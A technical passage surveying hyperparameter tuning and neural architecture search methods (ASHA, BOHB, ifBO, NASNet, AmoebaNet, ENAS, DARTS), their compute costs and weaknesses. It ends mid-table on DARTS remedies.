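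The 14% isn't an estimate of how often early stopping fails. Early stopping can fail even with well-behaved curves if they cross, as A's and B's do, and an ill-behaved curve does no harm if its configuration would not have won anyway.

Evidence from small neural networks is more favourable to early stopping. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) tested a simple rule that stops every network after the same number of epochs, whatever its score, and then trains the best three fully. With 200 random configurations and a limit of one epoch, this takes 500 epochs, against 20,000 for training all of them to 100 epochs. Across 17 datasets, three more sophisticated methods, a form of successive halving and two that predict learning curves, did little or no better than a well-chosen fixed limit. A limit of one epoch often caused no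 significant loss of accuracy.

If this holds more widely, most of Hyperband's gain over random search comes from making trials short, and little from its schedule. Li and colleagues' results support this, because repeating the most aggressive bracket beat the full algorithm in all but two of their experiments. But Egele and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, mostly on small datasets. Their search space for classification also included learning rates as high as 10 and networks whose weights all start at zero. Many of those configurations presumably fail in the first epoch, which makes the crude rule look better.

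### ASHA: halving on many machines

Successive halving is awkward to run in parallel because each round has to finish before the next can start. If one configuration trains slowly or its machine crashes, the other machines wait. In *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) removed this wait with ASHA, the asynchronous successive halving algorithm. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA looks for a configuration that ranks in the top $1/\eta$ of those that have finished the same round so far, and trains it further. If there is none, it starts a new random configuration.

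ASHA promotes some configurations that drop out of the top group once later results come in. With $n$ configurations in the first round, it makes roughly $\sqrt{n}$ such mistakes, or about 32 when $n$ is 1,000. In tests on a single machine, these mistakes made no noticeable difference to the results.

Running experiments in parallel mainly reduces waiting time. On one CIFAR-10 problem, a single machine took nearly 400 minutes to find a configuration with an error below 21%, while 25 machines took about 40. The 25 machines finished ten times sooner but used around 1,000 machine-minutes, two and a half times as much compute. On a harder problem, 25 machines cut the time from about 700 minutes to under 25, using essentially no extra compute.

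ASHA was 1.5 times as fast as ordinary parallel halving on the first problem. Its lead was larger on the second, where training times varied a lot. A full run there took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes. Li and colleagues also applied ASHA to architecture search.

The largest of the original ASHA experiments used 500 machines to tune a language model. ASHA reached a perplexity below 80 about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's internal Bayesian tuning service. Its best model reached 76.6, against a published 78.4 for a large model of the same type. But the comparison put Vizier at a disadvantage. Vizier ran without its own early-stopping rule because of a bug, and some configurations had perplexities orders of magnitude above the average, which degraded its statistical model.

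### BOHB: adding a model of the space

Hyperband chooses every new configuration at random, regardless of earlier results. BOHB, by Falkner and colleagues, keeps Hyperband's brackets but uses a model much like TPE to propose most of the configurations. It fits this model only to runs of the longest training length that has at least three more results than there are hyperparameters. Misleading scores from short runs therefore lose their influence as longer runs accumulate.

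BOHB still draws a fixed share $\rho$ of its configurations at random, so even if every short run is misleading, it is at most $(s_{\max}+1)/\rho$ times slower than random search. With five brackets and a third of the draws random, that limit is 15 times. This worst-case slowdown is large, but in Falkner and colleagues' experiments BOHB did far better than random search.

In the simulated network-tuning problems where BOHB reached Hyperband's final result 100 times sooner, ordinary Bayesian optimisation started slowly but eventually found better configurations than Hyperband. Its speed-up over random search was comparable to BOHB's speed-up over Hyperband. The gains from stopping bad runs early and from modelling the results therefore seem largely separate. Early stopping helps from the start, while the model helps once it has enough results, whether or not the search stops runs early.

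The benefit of BOHB's model varied with the problem. When Falkner and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters of a reinforcement-learning program, BOHB performed about as well as Hyperband at first and ended with a much better configuration. For a support vector machine with two hyperparameters, BOHB was only slightly better than Hyperband. On an artificial problem with 64 dimensions, TPE and SMAC overtook BOHB, because results from noisy evaluations that used little compute no longer improved its model.

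BOHB did less well in the ASHA experiments. In the single-machine tests on CIFAR-10, plain successive halving with random draws did about as well as BOHB. With 25 machines, BOHB found a slightly better final configuration than ASHA on one problem but did clearly worse on the other, where its model tended to select configurations that took longer to train. Each team was testing its own method, but the results don't really conflict. BOHB's hundredfold gain appeared late in long searches, when random draws had almost stopped producing improvements, and the ASHA tests with 25 machines lasted only 150 minutes.

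### Predicting the rest of the curve

Halving compares configurations by their current scores. A program could instead predict the rest of each learning curve, and so keep a configuration that started slowly but is still improving fast. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) traces this idea to 1994, when Corinna Cortes and colleagues fitted power laws to decide whether a neural network was worth training fully. Swersky, Snoek and Adams extended the idea in *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2014) with a program that pauses runs instead of ending them, and resumes any whose prospects improve.

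*In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues, 2024) presents ifBO, a recent version of freeze-thaw Bayesian optimization built around a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The researchers trained the transformer entirely on artificial learning curves. During a search, it uses all the partial curves so far to predict how each will continue, with a measure of uncertainty. The program then trains one configuration for one more step and predicts again.

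To choose that configuration, ifBO estimates the chance that each one will exceed a target score $T$ within $h$ more steps:

$$P\big(\text{score of } \lambda \text{ after } b_\lambda + h \text{ steps} > T\big),$$

where $b_\lambda$ is the number of steps that configuration $\lambda$ has already had. It draws a new $h$ and $T$ at random each time. A small $h$ favours runs that are about to improve, while a large one gives slow starters a chance.

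Rakotoarison and colleagues tested ifBO on three collections of recorded training runs, with a budget of 1,000 steps, equal to 20 full trainings on two of them. Methods that pause and resume runs did better than Hyperband, ASHA and random search, and ifBO had the best average rank on all three collections. But accurate prediction wasn't enough by itself. A version that kept the predictor but chose configurations by expected improvement was among the worst the team tried. Because the predictor's uncertainty estimates were realistic, expected improvement kept choosing the configurations whose predictions were most uncertain.

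*ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) matched ifBO's results on the same three collections with a predictor less than a tenth of the size. Its predictor handles up to 128 hyperparameters, compared with ten for ifBO's. Both methods again beat random search, and ASHA came closest to them on one collection.

The ifBO paper doesn't compare its method with Egele and colleagues' fixed limit. In Egele and colleagues' experiments, an earlier predictor from the same family as ifBO's saved hardly any training, apparently because its forecasts were too optimistic for it to stop runs early. That predictor evaluated one run at a time and couldn't resume runs it had stopped, so the result may not apply to ifBO. Rakotoarison and colleagues say that pretraining a large language model is still a challenge for ifBO.

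## Reinforcement learning and evolution at thousands of GPU-days, 2016 to 2018

Most searches before 2016 tuned networks whose basic design people had already fixed. Late that year, Zoph and Le at Google Brain automated much of the design as well. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they used 800 GPUs to train one neural network to design others.

### A network that designs networks

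The designing network, called the controller, is a small recurrent network, so it produces a sequence one item at a time, with each item depending on the earlier ones. For an image classifier, it selects the height of the first layer's filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), then their width, then their number, before moving to the next layer. In the first CIFAR-10 search, height and width could each be 1, 3, 5 or 7, and there could be 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. The controller also selects which earlier layers feed into each new one, so it can create skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow.

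The search repeats three steps:

1. The controller writes out an architecture, drawing each choice at random from the probabilities it currently gives the options.
2. A GPU trains that network for 50 epochs on 45,000 images and scores it on 5,000 others.
3. The program turns the score into a reward and uses it to adjust the controller's weights, which changes the probabilities for the next architecture.

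Learning from a reward in this way is called reinforcement learning. Ordinary training wouldn't work here, because nobody can calculate how a network's accuracy changes with a small change in a choice such as "3 or 5". Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the rewards. Let $\theta$ be the controller's weights, $a_1, \dots, a_T$ its choices for one architecture, and $R$ the reward. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. From a batch of $m$ trained architectures, the program estimates the gradient as

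$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1}, \dots, a_1; \theta)\,(R_k - b),$$

where the choices in the inner sum are those of architecture $k$, and $b$ is a moving average of earlier rewards. If an architecture beats the average, the update makes all its choices more likely. If it falls short, they become less likely. Subtracting $b$ leaves the gradient correct on average but makes it much less noisy.

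The reward was the cube of the best validation accuracy from the last five epochs. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so 90% and 94%, which are 4 points apart, become rewards of 0.73 and 0.83, which are 10 points apart. With the baseline $b$ at 0.78, the update lowers the probability of the first network's design choices about as strongly as it raises the probability of the second's.

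REINFORCE uses trials inefficiently because its update gives every choice in a network the same credit, even if the network did well because of one good skip connection. Identifying which choices mattered requires averaging over many networks, and the controller learned from 12,800.

These are the results on CIFAR-10, with the best hand-designed networks of the time for comparison:

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Test error |
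|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, basic space | 15 | 4.2 million | 5.50% |
| Controller also chooses strides | 20 | 2.5 million | 6.01% |
| Controller, with pooling layers | 39 | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| The same, with 40 more filters per layer | 39 | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| DenseNet (hand-designed) | 100 | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC (hand-designed) | 190 | 25.6 million | 3.46% |

(The stride is how far a filter moves at each step, and pooling shrinks the image by summarising small patches.)

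The second search did worse than the first, even though its space contained all of the first one's. A perfect search would have done at least as well, so 12,800 trials were far too few to exhaust the larger space. Chance may explain part of the gap.

Zoph and Le's program roughly matched the best human designs, with a fair amount of human help. They compared its 3.65% error with DenseNet's 3.74%, but that 0.09-point lead is only about half the standard error on 10,000 test images. DenseNet-BC had a lower error than both, though Zoph and Le didn't consider the comparison exact because it used an extra technique to save parameters. People decided where the pooling layers would go, ran a small grid search over the learning rate and other settings after the controller had finished, and added 40 filters to each layer, which cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%.

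The result on Penn Treebank was stronger. There the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a language model applies at every word, from about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possibilities. After up to 15,000 trials and another grid search, the best model had a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. A version about the same size as that earlier model still reached 64.0. The cell also gave a small improvement when Zoph and Le put it into Google's translation system without retuning.

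### How much compute the first search used

Zoph and Le don't say how long the search ran, and later sources disagree. White and colleagues give two weeks, while Elsken and colleagues give three to four weeks, as do Dong and Yang (2019) in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*.

| Duration on 800 GPUs | GPU-days | GPU-hours for each of 12,800 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11,200 | 21 |
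| 21 days | 16,800 | 32 |
| 28 days | 22,400 | 42 |

The search probably lasted 28 days, because Zoph and Le, who ran it, co-wrote the follow-up paper that gives this figure. That paper, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), states that the earlier search used 800 GPUs for 28 days. *NeuNetS* (2019) gives the same duration. The follow-up paper reports the total as "22,400 GPU-hours", which is too low by a factor of 24 because the correct unit is GPU-days. *NSGA-Net* (2018) repeats the mistake in its table of compute used.

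Still, 42 hours is suspiciously long for 50 epochs on tiny images. A later architecture search at Google, using the same type of GPU, needed under four hours for 25 epochs. The 28 days may therefore cover more than one of the three CIFAR-10 searches. If they cover all three, a single search used about 7,500 GPU-days.

### NASNet: searching for a cell

Zoph and colleagues kept the controller but had it design only the cells, which people then stacked in a fixed layout. It designed two kinds of cell, a normal cell that preserves the image's height and width and a reduction cell that halves them. Every copy of a cell has the same structure but learns its own weights.

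A cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and consists of five blocks. For each block the controller makes five choices: two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add the results or join them side by side. Later blocks can use the outputs of earlier ones. The controller therefore makes 50 choices for the two cells, which allow about $10^{35}$ architectures by White and colleagues' count.

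Because a cell doesn't depend on the depth of the network or the size of the image, it can be tested in a small network that takes little compute to train and then used in a large one. Zoph and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 with short stacks of cells trained for 20 epochs. They tested 20,000 architectures on 500 GPUs in four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, then trained the best 250 to convergence to choose the best one.

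The team's estimated sevenfold speed-up already allows for faster chips. The new search trained more networks than the old one, so fewer trials can't explain it. On the published figures, each trial took 2.4 GPU-hours instead of 42. Newer chips account for perhaps a factor of two of that reduction, and most of the rest must come from smaller networks and shorter training, which could serve as a good proxy because the search was for a cell.

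The 2,000 GPU-day figure also omits some of the computation. The team ran at least three searches, since the paper names three networks from its "best three searches", and it ran preliminary experiments to work out the search space.

On CIFAR-10 the largest NASNet had an error of 2.40%, compared with 2.56% for the best hand-designed network. Both were trained with cutout, which hides a random square of each training image. Without cutout, the hand-designed network had the lower error, 2.86% compared with 2.97%. Adding cutout to a small NASNet reduced its error from 3.41% to 2.65%, an improvement several times larger than the difference between the hand-designed network and the largest NASNet.

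ImageNet provided better evidence for the search, which had used no ImageNet data. Zoph and colleagues stacked more copies of the CIFAR-10 cells, trained the weights from scratch on ImageNet and reached 82.7% accuracy. The best published hand-designed network had reached 81.5%. An unpublished one, SENet, matched NASNet's accuracy but needed nearly 80% more arithmetic per image. Among networks small enough for a phone, NASNet reached 74.0%, a substantial improvement on the 70.9% of a human design that used a similar amount of arithmetic.

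### AmoebaNet: evolution with a limited lifespan

Evolutionary search is older and simpler than the controller approach. It keeps a population of architectures, copies good ones with small random changes and drops others. One large attempt had used 250 GPUs for almost 11 days, according to *NeuNetS*, but evolved image classifiers had remained less accurate than the best hand-designed ones.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, applied evolution to the NASNet space with one unusual rule:

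1. Train 100 random architectures to form the population.
2. Draw 25 of them at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and make one random change, such as swapping an operation or reconnecting an input.
4. Train the copy and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest architecture, however good it is, and return to step 2.

The usual approach removes the worst architecture in the sample instead. Real and colleagues suspected that this favours architectures that scored well by luck. Training is noisy, so a mediocre architecture sometimes gets a high score and can then stay in the population for the whole search, producing many descendants. With ageing, an architecture survives only through its descendants, which have to train from scratch and score well again.

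"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" tested ageing, which removes the oldest network from the population, against the usual rule of removing the worst. On an artificial problem whose only difficulty was a noisy score, ageing was never worse and was clearly better when the problem had many dimensions. In small-scale tests on real networks, ageing gave significantly better results in four out of five settings, and the runs in the fifth were extremely short.

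### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search at equal budgets

Real and colleagues also ran the first controlled comparison of architecture-search methods for image classification. They tuned evolution and reinforcement learning separately, then ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each on CIFAR-10, using the same search space and training code. Each run trained 20,000 small networks and took about seven days on 450 GPUs, or about 3,150 GPU-days. All 15 runs took about 47,000 GPU-days.

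Evolution improved fastest at the start and reached half of its maximum accuracy in about half the time reinforcement learning took. Real and colleagues did not report this as a general speed-up factor because the ratio depends on the target accuracy. By the end the two methods were equally accurate, but the evolved networks needed less arithmetic.

Random search came third, about 2 percentage points behind reinforcement learning and evolution on the small networks used during the search, according to Elsken and colleagues. After the team enlarged the best networks and trained them for longer, random search had a test error of about 4%, and the other two had about 3.5%. Some narrowing is expected because all the errors fall when networks get bigger, but a lead measured on the small networks still overstates the user's final gain.

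Zoph and colleagues had made a similar comparison for NASNet. They describe random search as "slightly worse" than reinforcement learning in one place, and in another put the gap at over 1 percentage point after 20 epochs of training. They note that the gap was smaller than in Zoph and Le's original work, where the controller had clearly beaten random search at designing language-model cells. They took the smaller gap as a sign that the NASNet search space was well constructed.

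Random search in the cell space reached about 4% error, compared with 4.47% for the trained controller in the older whole-network space before people added filters. This gap of about half a point gives a rough estimate of how much the cell space itself contributed, and it is about as large as the margin by which adaptive methods then beat random search in the cell space. However, the training recipe had also improved in the meantime, so the change of space can't account for the whole gap between the first two results.

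Random search also had the benefit of 20,000 trials. Neither team reports the error of a typical random architecture at full size, which would show what the space supplies by itself. (Later researchers measured this directly.)

Evolution and reinforcement learning added half a point over random search, removing about an eighth of the errors. This appears to be a real gain from choosing trials well, since five repeats of each method support it. The advantage could be much larger in compute, because doubling the number of random draws only moves the expected best from the top 0.005% to the top 0.0025%. Real and colleagues thought random search might catch up if it ran for a very long time, but nobody ran it long enough to find out.

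The gap was even smaller in a different search space. In *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (2017), Hanxiao Liu and colleagues built networks from small patterns nested inside larger ones. Elsken and colleagues report that in this space random search reached 3.9% error on CIFAR-10 and 21.0% on ImageNet, while evolution reached 3.75% and 20.3%. The CIFAR-10 difference is within the noise of a 10,000-image test.

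### Known good parts

Random choice did well in these spaces, which isn't surprising because people had already made many of the design choices that the controller would otherwise have had to discover. Zoph and colleagues picked the 13 operations in their space for "prevalence in the CNN literature" (CNNs are convolutional networks). The repeated cell also came from human designs such as Inception and ResNet. The team used preliminary experiments to settle further details, including the order of operations within a layer and the rule that one type of convolution always runs twice in a row.

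The search space for language models was similar. Zoph and Le gave every candidate cell a memory variable modelled on the one in the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard hand-designed cell. The best cell the search found resembled an LSTM in the first few steps of its calculations.

Some of what the searches found was already known. Real and colleagues noticed that evolution favoured cells with many branches feeding into the output, and confirmed that more branches gave higher accuracy. The designers of ResNeXt, a hand-made network, had already found this.

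People also played a large part after the search. The evolved network AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8% on ImageNet, essentially tying with the largest NASNet, which was about the same size. It reached a record 83.9% after Real and colleagues widened it until they ran out of memory, giving it more than five times as many parameters. To make another version, AmoebaNet-D, they identified mutations that were still helping late in a search and applied more of them by hand. AmoebaNet-D won a contest to train an ImageNet classifier to a set accuracy at the lowest cost. Training it cost $49.30, 16% less than the second-placed entry, a ResNet on the same hardware.

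So it is hard to separate the human contribution from the program's. The searches combined familiar parts in ways that worked better than the combinations people had published, most clearly for networks small enough to run on phones. These experiments couldn't show whether the same methods could also have found the parts.

### Ordinary LSTMs with better settings

The lead on language modelling didn't last. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that new architectures were winning partly because researchers had tuned them more carefully than the older ones. They used an automatic tuner to choose hyperparameters for the LSTM and two newer designs, the recurrent highway network that had held the previous record on Penn Treebank and the cell that Zoph and Le's controller had found. With the right regularisation (measures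 that stop a network memorising its training data), standard LSTMs beat the newer models and set records on Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a larger collection of text.

The figures Dong and Yang collected give an idea of the size of the effect. They list a perplexity of 58.8 for another team's carefully tuned LSTM and 64.0 for the searched cell in a model of about the same size. This comparison is less fair to the cell than the one by Melis and colleagues, who tuned every design, because the cell's model here used older regularisation.

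The controller had searched over the structure of the cell, which turned out to matter less than the other hyperparameters. Zoph and Le had held those fixed, with only a grid search at the end. The result that beat theirs also came from automated search rather than human experts, but that search worked on different variables. Its tuner was Vizier, Google's Bayesian optimisation service, as *Analysing Dropout and Compounding Errors in Neural Language Models* (2018) describes.

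### The public criticism of 2018

By then architecture search had become part of how Google presented its AI business. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, hoped that AutoML would let hundreds of thousands of developers design neural networks for their own needs. In January 2018 Google launched a commercial service, Cloud AutoML, and cited the NASNet paper in the announcement. In March Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, suggested that a hundred times more computing power might replace machine-learning expertise, with architecture search as his only example.

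Rachel Thomas of fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning, publicly disputed these claims that summer. She argued that choosing an architecture is rarely the hard part of a machine-learning project, and that cleaning the data takes far more time. She also saw no evidence that each new dataset needs its own architecture. Most practitioners can adapt a pretrained network to their data, which needs less data and much less compute. She pointed out that Google sells computing power, so it gains if people believe that compute is what they lack. She also noted that new methods which share weights between architectures had cut the compute needed for a search by a factor of about a thousand, and that Dean was a co-author of one of them.

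Thomas didn't think the research was useless. She considered it helpful for a few laboratories to search for architectures and publish what they found.

Defenders could also point out that the NASNet cell came from one search on CIFAR-10 and then worked on ImageNet and in object detection, so the compute used in the search could be divided among all the projects that used the cell. With a thousand projects, that would be two GPU-days each. Google's product also used the method Thomas recommended, adapting trained networks, alongside architecture search. Thomas said she knew of no widely entered competition that architecture search had won. AmoebaNet-D's win on training cost is a partial answer. Elsken and colleagues also mention automatically tuned networks that had beaten human experts on competition datasets in 2016, though these used Bayesian optimisation and far less compute.

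None of this shows that ordinary developers needed to run such searches themselves. The argument from reuse supports Thomas, because if one cell works nearly everywhere, hardly anyone has to search for another. The AutoML researchers took her seriously enough to invite her to give a keynote at their 2019 workshop. In the abstract, *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML*, Thomas (2019) wrote that fast.ai had helped these non-experts without using any methods from the AutoML literature.

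## Estimating an architecture's quality without training it, 2017 to 2022

The NASNet search trained 20,000 networks and discarded nearly all their weights after scoring them. From 2017, researchers looked for ways to score an architecture without training it first. The most influential was weight sharing, which trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, then scores each candidate with the weights its part already has.

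Suppose a cell has ten positions, and each can hold a small convolution, a large convolution or a pooling operation. That makes $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible cells. A network that holds all three operations at every position contains only 30 operations, and training it once gives weights for all 59,049 cells. To score one cell, the program switches off the 20 operations that cell doesn't use and runs validation images through the remaining 10.

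### ENAS: a controller with shared weights

Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, applied weight sharing to Zoph and Le's controller. (Zoph, Le and Jeff Dean were among the co-authors.) Their method, ENAS, alternates between two phases:

1. Keep the controller fixed and train the shared weights for one pass through the training data. Each small batch of images updates only the weights of one architecture, drawn from the controller.
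2. Keep the shared weights fixed and train the controller with REINFORCE, typically for 2,000 steps. The reward is an architecture's accuracy on one batch of validation images.

At the end of the search, the program draws several architectures from the controller, scores each on a single validation batch, and retrains only the highest-scoring one from scratch.

ENAS took 11.5 hours to search for cells on one GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. The resulting network had a CIFAR-10 error of 2.89% with cutout, compared with 2.65% for a NASNet of similar size. ENAS also searched over whole networks in about seven hours. The network it found had an error of 4.23%, slightly lower than the 4.47% from Zoph and Le's search, but it had three times as many parameters.

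Pham and colleagues also tested whether the controller mattered. A random pair of cells had an error of 6.77%, compared with 3.54% for the ENAS cells without cutout. This was a single draw, so it gives only a rough idea of the average quality of the space. In a second test, they trained the shared weights with a controller that never learned, and the large shared network had an error of 8.92%. They took this as evidence that the controller was crucial, but the test is weak because they measured the shared network itself and didn't use it to select an architecture to retrain.

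### DARTS: search by gradient descent

ENAS still picks one architecture at a time. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, ran all the operations at once and let gradient descent adjust how much each contributes. On every connection in the cell, the input $x$ passes through a weighted mixture of the candidate operations $\mathcal{O}$:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x).$$

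Each $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable number that starts at zero, so every operation begins with an equal share. If a connection has three candidate operations and their values become 1, 0 and 0, their shares become 58%, 21% and 21%. The image search used eight operations, including one that outputs nothing and so represents no connection. There were 14 connections in each of two kinds of cell, so 224 numbers describe the whole architecture.

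The search problem has the same two levels as before, except that $\alpha$ now varies continuously. Computing the fully trained weights $w^*(\alpha)$ would mean training the network to the end after every small change in $\alpha$. DARTS replaces it with the result of one training step of size $\xi$:

$$w^*(\alpha) \approx w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha).$$

The program then alternates between changing $\alpha$ to lower the validation loss at these approximate weights, and changing $w$ to lower the training loss.

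The first-order approximation sets $\xi = 0$, which treats the current weights as the best ones for any nearby $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with a toy problem that has a single weight $w$, with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = (w - \alpha)^2$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1$. The best weight is always $w = \alpha$, so the true validation loss is $(\alpha - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $\alpha = 1$. With $w$ held constant, the slope of the validation loss with respect to $\alpha$ is $w - 2$, so the first-order method settles at $\alpha = w = 2$, where the loss is 1 instead of 0. With $\xi = 0.5$, one training step moves $w$ exactly to the best weight, and the search finds $\alpha = 1$.

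On CIFAR-10, the first-order version reached 3.00% error and the full version 2.76%, both with cutout. The error rose to 3.56% when Liu and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ and $w$ together on all the data instead of keeping the validation data separate.

To turn the mixture into an architecture, DARTS keeps the two strongest incoming operations for each node in the cell and discards the rest. In the example above, the operation it kept had supplied only 58% of the signal. DARTS then stacks copies of the cell into a network of 20 cells, compared with eight during the search, and trains it from scratch for 600 epochs.

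DARTS computes every operation at every step, which takes time and memory. Dong and Yang instead sampled one operation per connection at each step, using a method that still allowed gradients. Their search took four hours on a V100, a data-centre GPU, and reached an error of 2.82%.

### One-shot models without a controller

ENAS and DARTS both search for good architectures while the shared weights are still training. In *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search*, Bender, Kindermans and colleagues (2018) separated training from search. They first trained the large network, called a one-shot model, without a controller. Then they drew architectures at random from about six billion possible cells, scored them with the shared weights and retrained the best.

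Their first difficulty was that operations that always run together come to depend on one another, so removing even an unimportant one could ruin the predictions. To prevent this, they randomly switched off parts of the network during training. An operation with $k$ inputs loses each of them with probability $r^{1/k}$, so it loses all of them with probability $r$, whatever $k$ is. With $r$ at 5%, each input drops out 22% of the time if there are two, and 65% of the time if there are seven.

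According to Bender and colleagues, one set of weights can help estimate the quality of billions of architectures because the one-shot model concentrates on its most useful operations. Switching those off hurts performance the most, so the size of the drop shows which operations a good architecture needs.

The selected architectures were only slightly more accurate than random ones. At one network width, the selected architectures averaged 95.5% and the random ones 95.0%. At four times that width, the averages were 96.1% and 95.8%. Networks with every operation switched on did about as well as the selected ones but had nearly twice as many parameters. The search was more useful for finding small networks. One selected group matched the accuracy of the network with every operation switched on, using about a quarter of its parameters.

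### The fall in reported search cost

The table gives the compute reported for each search. Most of the figures come from Liu and colleagues and from Pham and colleagues. An asterisk marks error rates for networks trained with cutout.

| Search | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error | Reduction from Zoph and Le |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, whole networks | 22,400 | 3.65% | 1 |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.55%* | 7 |
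| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.65%* | 11 |
| Progressive NAS, which grows cells from small to large | 225 | 3.41% | 100 |
| DARTS, full version | 4 | 2.76%* | 5,600 |
| DARTS, first-order | 1.5 | 3.00%* | 15,000 |
| ENAS, cells | 0.45 | 2.89%* | 50,000 |

NASNet is a fairer baseline than Zoph and Le's search because NASNet, ENAS and DARTS all searched for cells. Compared with NASNet, the full version of DARTS reduced compute by a factor of 500, and ENAS reduced it by a factor of about 4,400.

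The exact reduction factors are less certain than they look. Pham and colleagues list NASNet at 450 GPUs for three to four days, or 1,350 to 1,800 GPU-days, and their figures for Progressive NAS come to 150 GPU-days. The chips also differ, which could change the factors severalfold, but the reductions are by factors of hundreds or thousands.

Repeated runs matter more when comparing the newer methods. The 0.45 GPU-days for ENAS cover one search, while the 4 GPU-days for DARTS cover four. Liu and colleagues kept the best cell from those four searches. When they ran ENAS eight times and selected a cell the same way, it also used 4 GPU-days.

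The DARTS figure also leaves out 1 GPU-day for choosing among the four cells and 1.5 for training the final network, which bring the total to 6.5. NASNet's 2,000 leaves out the final training of 250 candidates. If each of those also took 1.5 GPU-days, the reduction from NASNet to DARTS would be about 365-fold instead of 500-fold. Liu and colleagues trained their final network ten times to report an average, which would have taken 15 GPU-days, nearly four times as much as the search.

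None of these figures includes tuning the search method. Bender and colleagues had to tune the dropout rate carefully before one-shot scores agreed well with the scores of separately trained networks. Checking that agreement requires training some networks separately. Dong and Yang got poor results when they searched directly on ImageNet with their CIFAR-10 settings, and they thought a large dataset might need different settings and careful tuning.

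Rerunning published code could also give a different result. Pham and colleagues reported a perplexity of 55.8 on Penn Treebank for the cell that ENAS found. Liu and colleagues got 63.1 with the released code, and 58.6 after training the cell with their own recipe. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reported that none of 12 recent papers on new NAS methods was exactly reproducible.

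### What shared weights assume

Weight sharing saves all this compute by assuming that shared weights rank architectures in the same order as separate training would. If $w_s$ stands for the shared weights, then for any two architectures $a$ and $b$ the search needs

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w_s, a) < \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w_s, b) \iff \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) < \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(b), b).$$

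Ning, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*, pointed out that nobody had thoroughly studied the quality of such estimates. Several teams then measured how well the two orders agree.

Scores from shared weights probably rank architectures differently than training each one separately would. The shared weights are a compromise between many architectures, and *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that this stops any single one from reaching its best performance. Some will lose more than others. In ENAS, the controller also affects which weights get trained. If an architecture scores well early by luck, the controller draws similar ones more often, which trains their weights further and raises their scores again.

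Operations also learn at different speeds. A skip connection in a DARTS cell copies its input, so it has nothing to learn and works from the first step, while a convolution starts with random weights and becomes useful only after training. Halfway through a search, the skip connection may therefore look better even if the convolution would perform better in a fully trained network.

### How DARTS fills networks with skip connections

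Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, showed that DARTS can fail badly even on small search spaces. They tested it on four. Three were subsets of the original space and should have been easier to search, but DARTS chose mostly skip connections in all three, including one where each connection could only be a convolution or a skip connection. In the fourth, the alternative to a convolution was an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in its main cell.

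They also built a space of just 81 architectures and trained every one in advance, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to the best architecture, but its choice got worse from about epoch 40. This decline didn't show in the search network's validation error, which had settled at a low value. DARTS was still optimizing the search network well, but the network performed poorly once it had been cut down and retrained.

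To find a warning sign, Zela and colleagues measured how sharply the validation loss curves as $\alpha$ changes. Near a minimum, moving a distance $\delta$ in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. DARTS moves $\alpha$ away from the minimum at the end of the search, when it replaces each mixture with its strongest operations, so the loss can jump if $\lambda$ is large. Across 24 architectures in one of the spaces, $\lambda$ had a correlation of 0.867 with the test error after retraining, and accuracy never dropped by a large amount at the replacement step when curvature was low.

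Their first remedy ends the search when $\lambda$, averaged over a few epochs, has risen by more than a third within five epochs, and returns the earlier architecture. (This stops a whole search, whereas Hyperband stops single trials.) The second penalises large weights more heavily during the search. Since nobody knows the right penalty in advance, they ran four searches with different penalties and kept the best result. These are the CIFAR-10 test errors, with four searches for every entry:

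| Choices on each connection | DARTS | Stopped by curvature | Four penalties |
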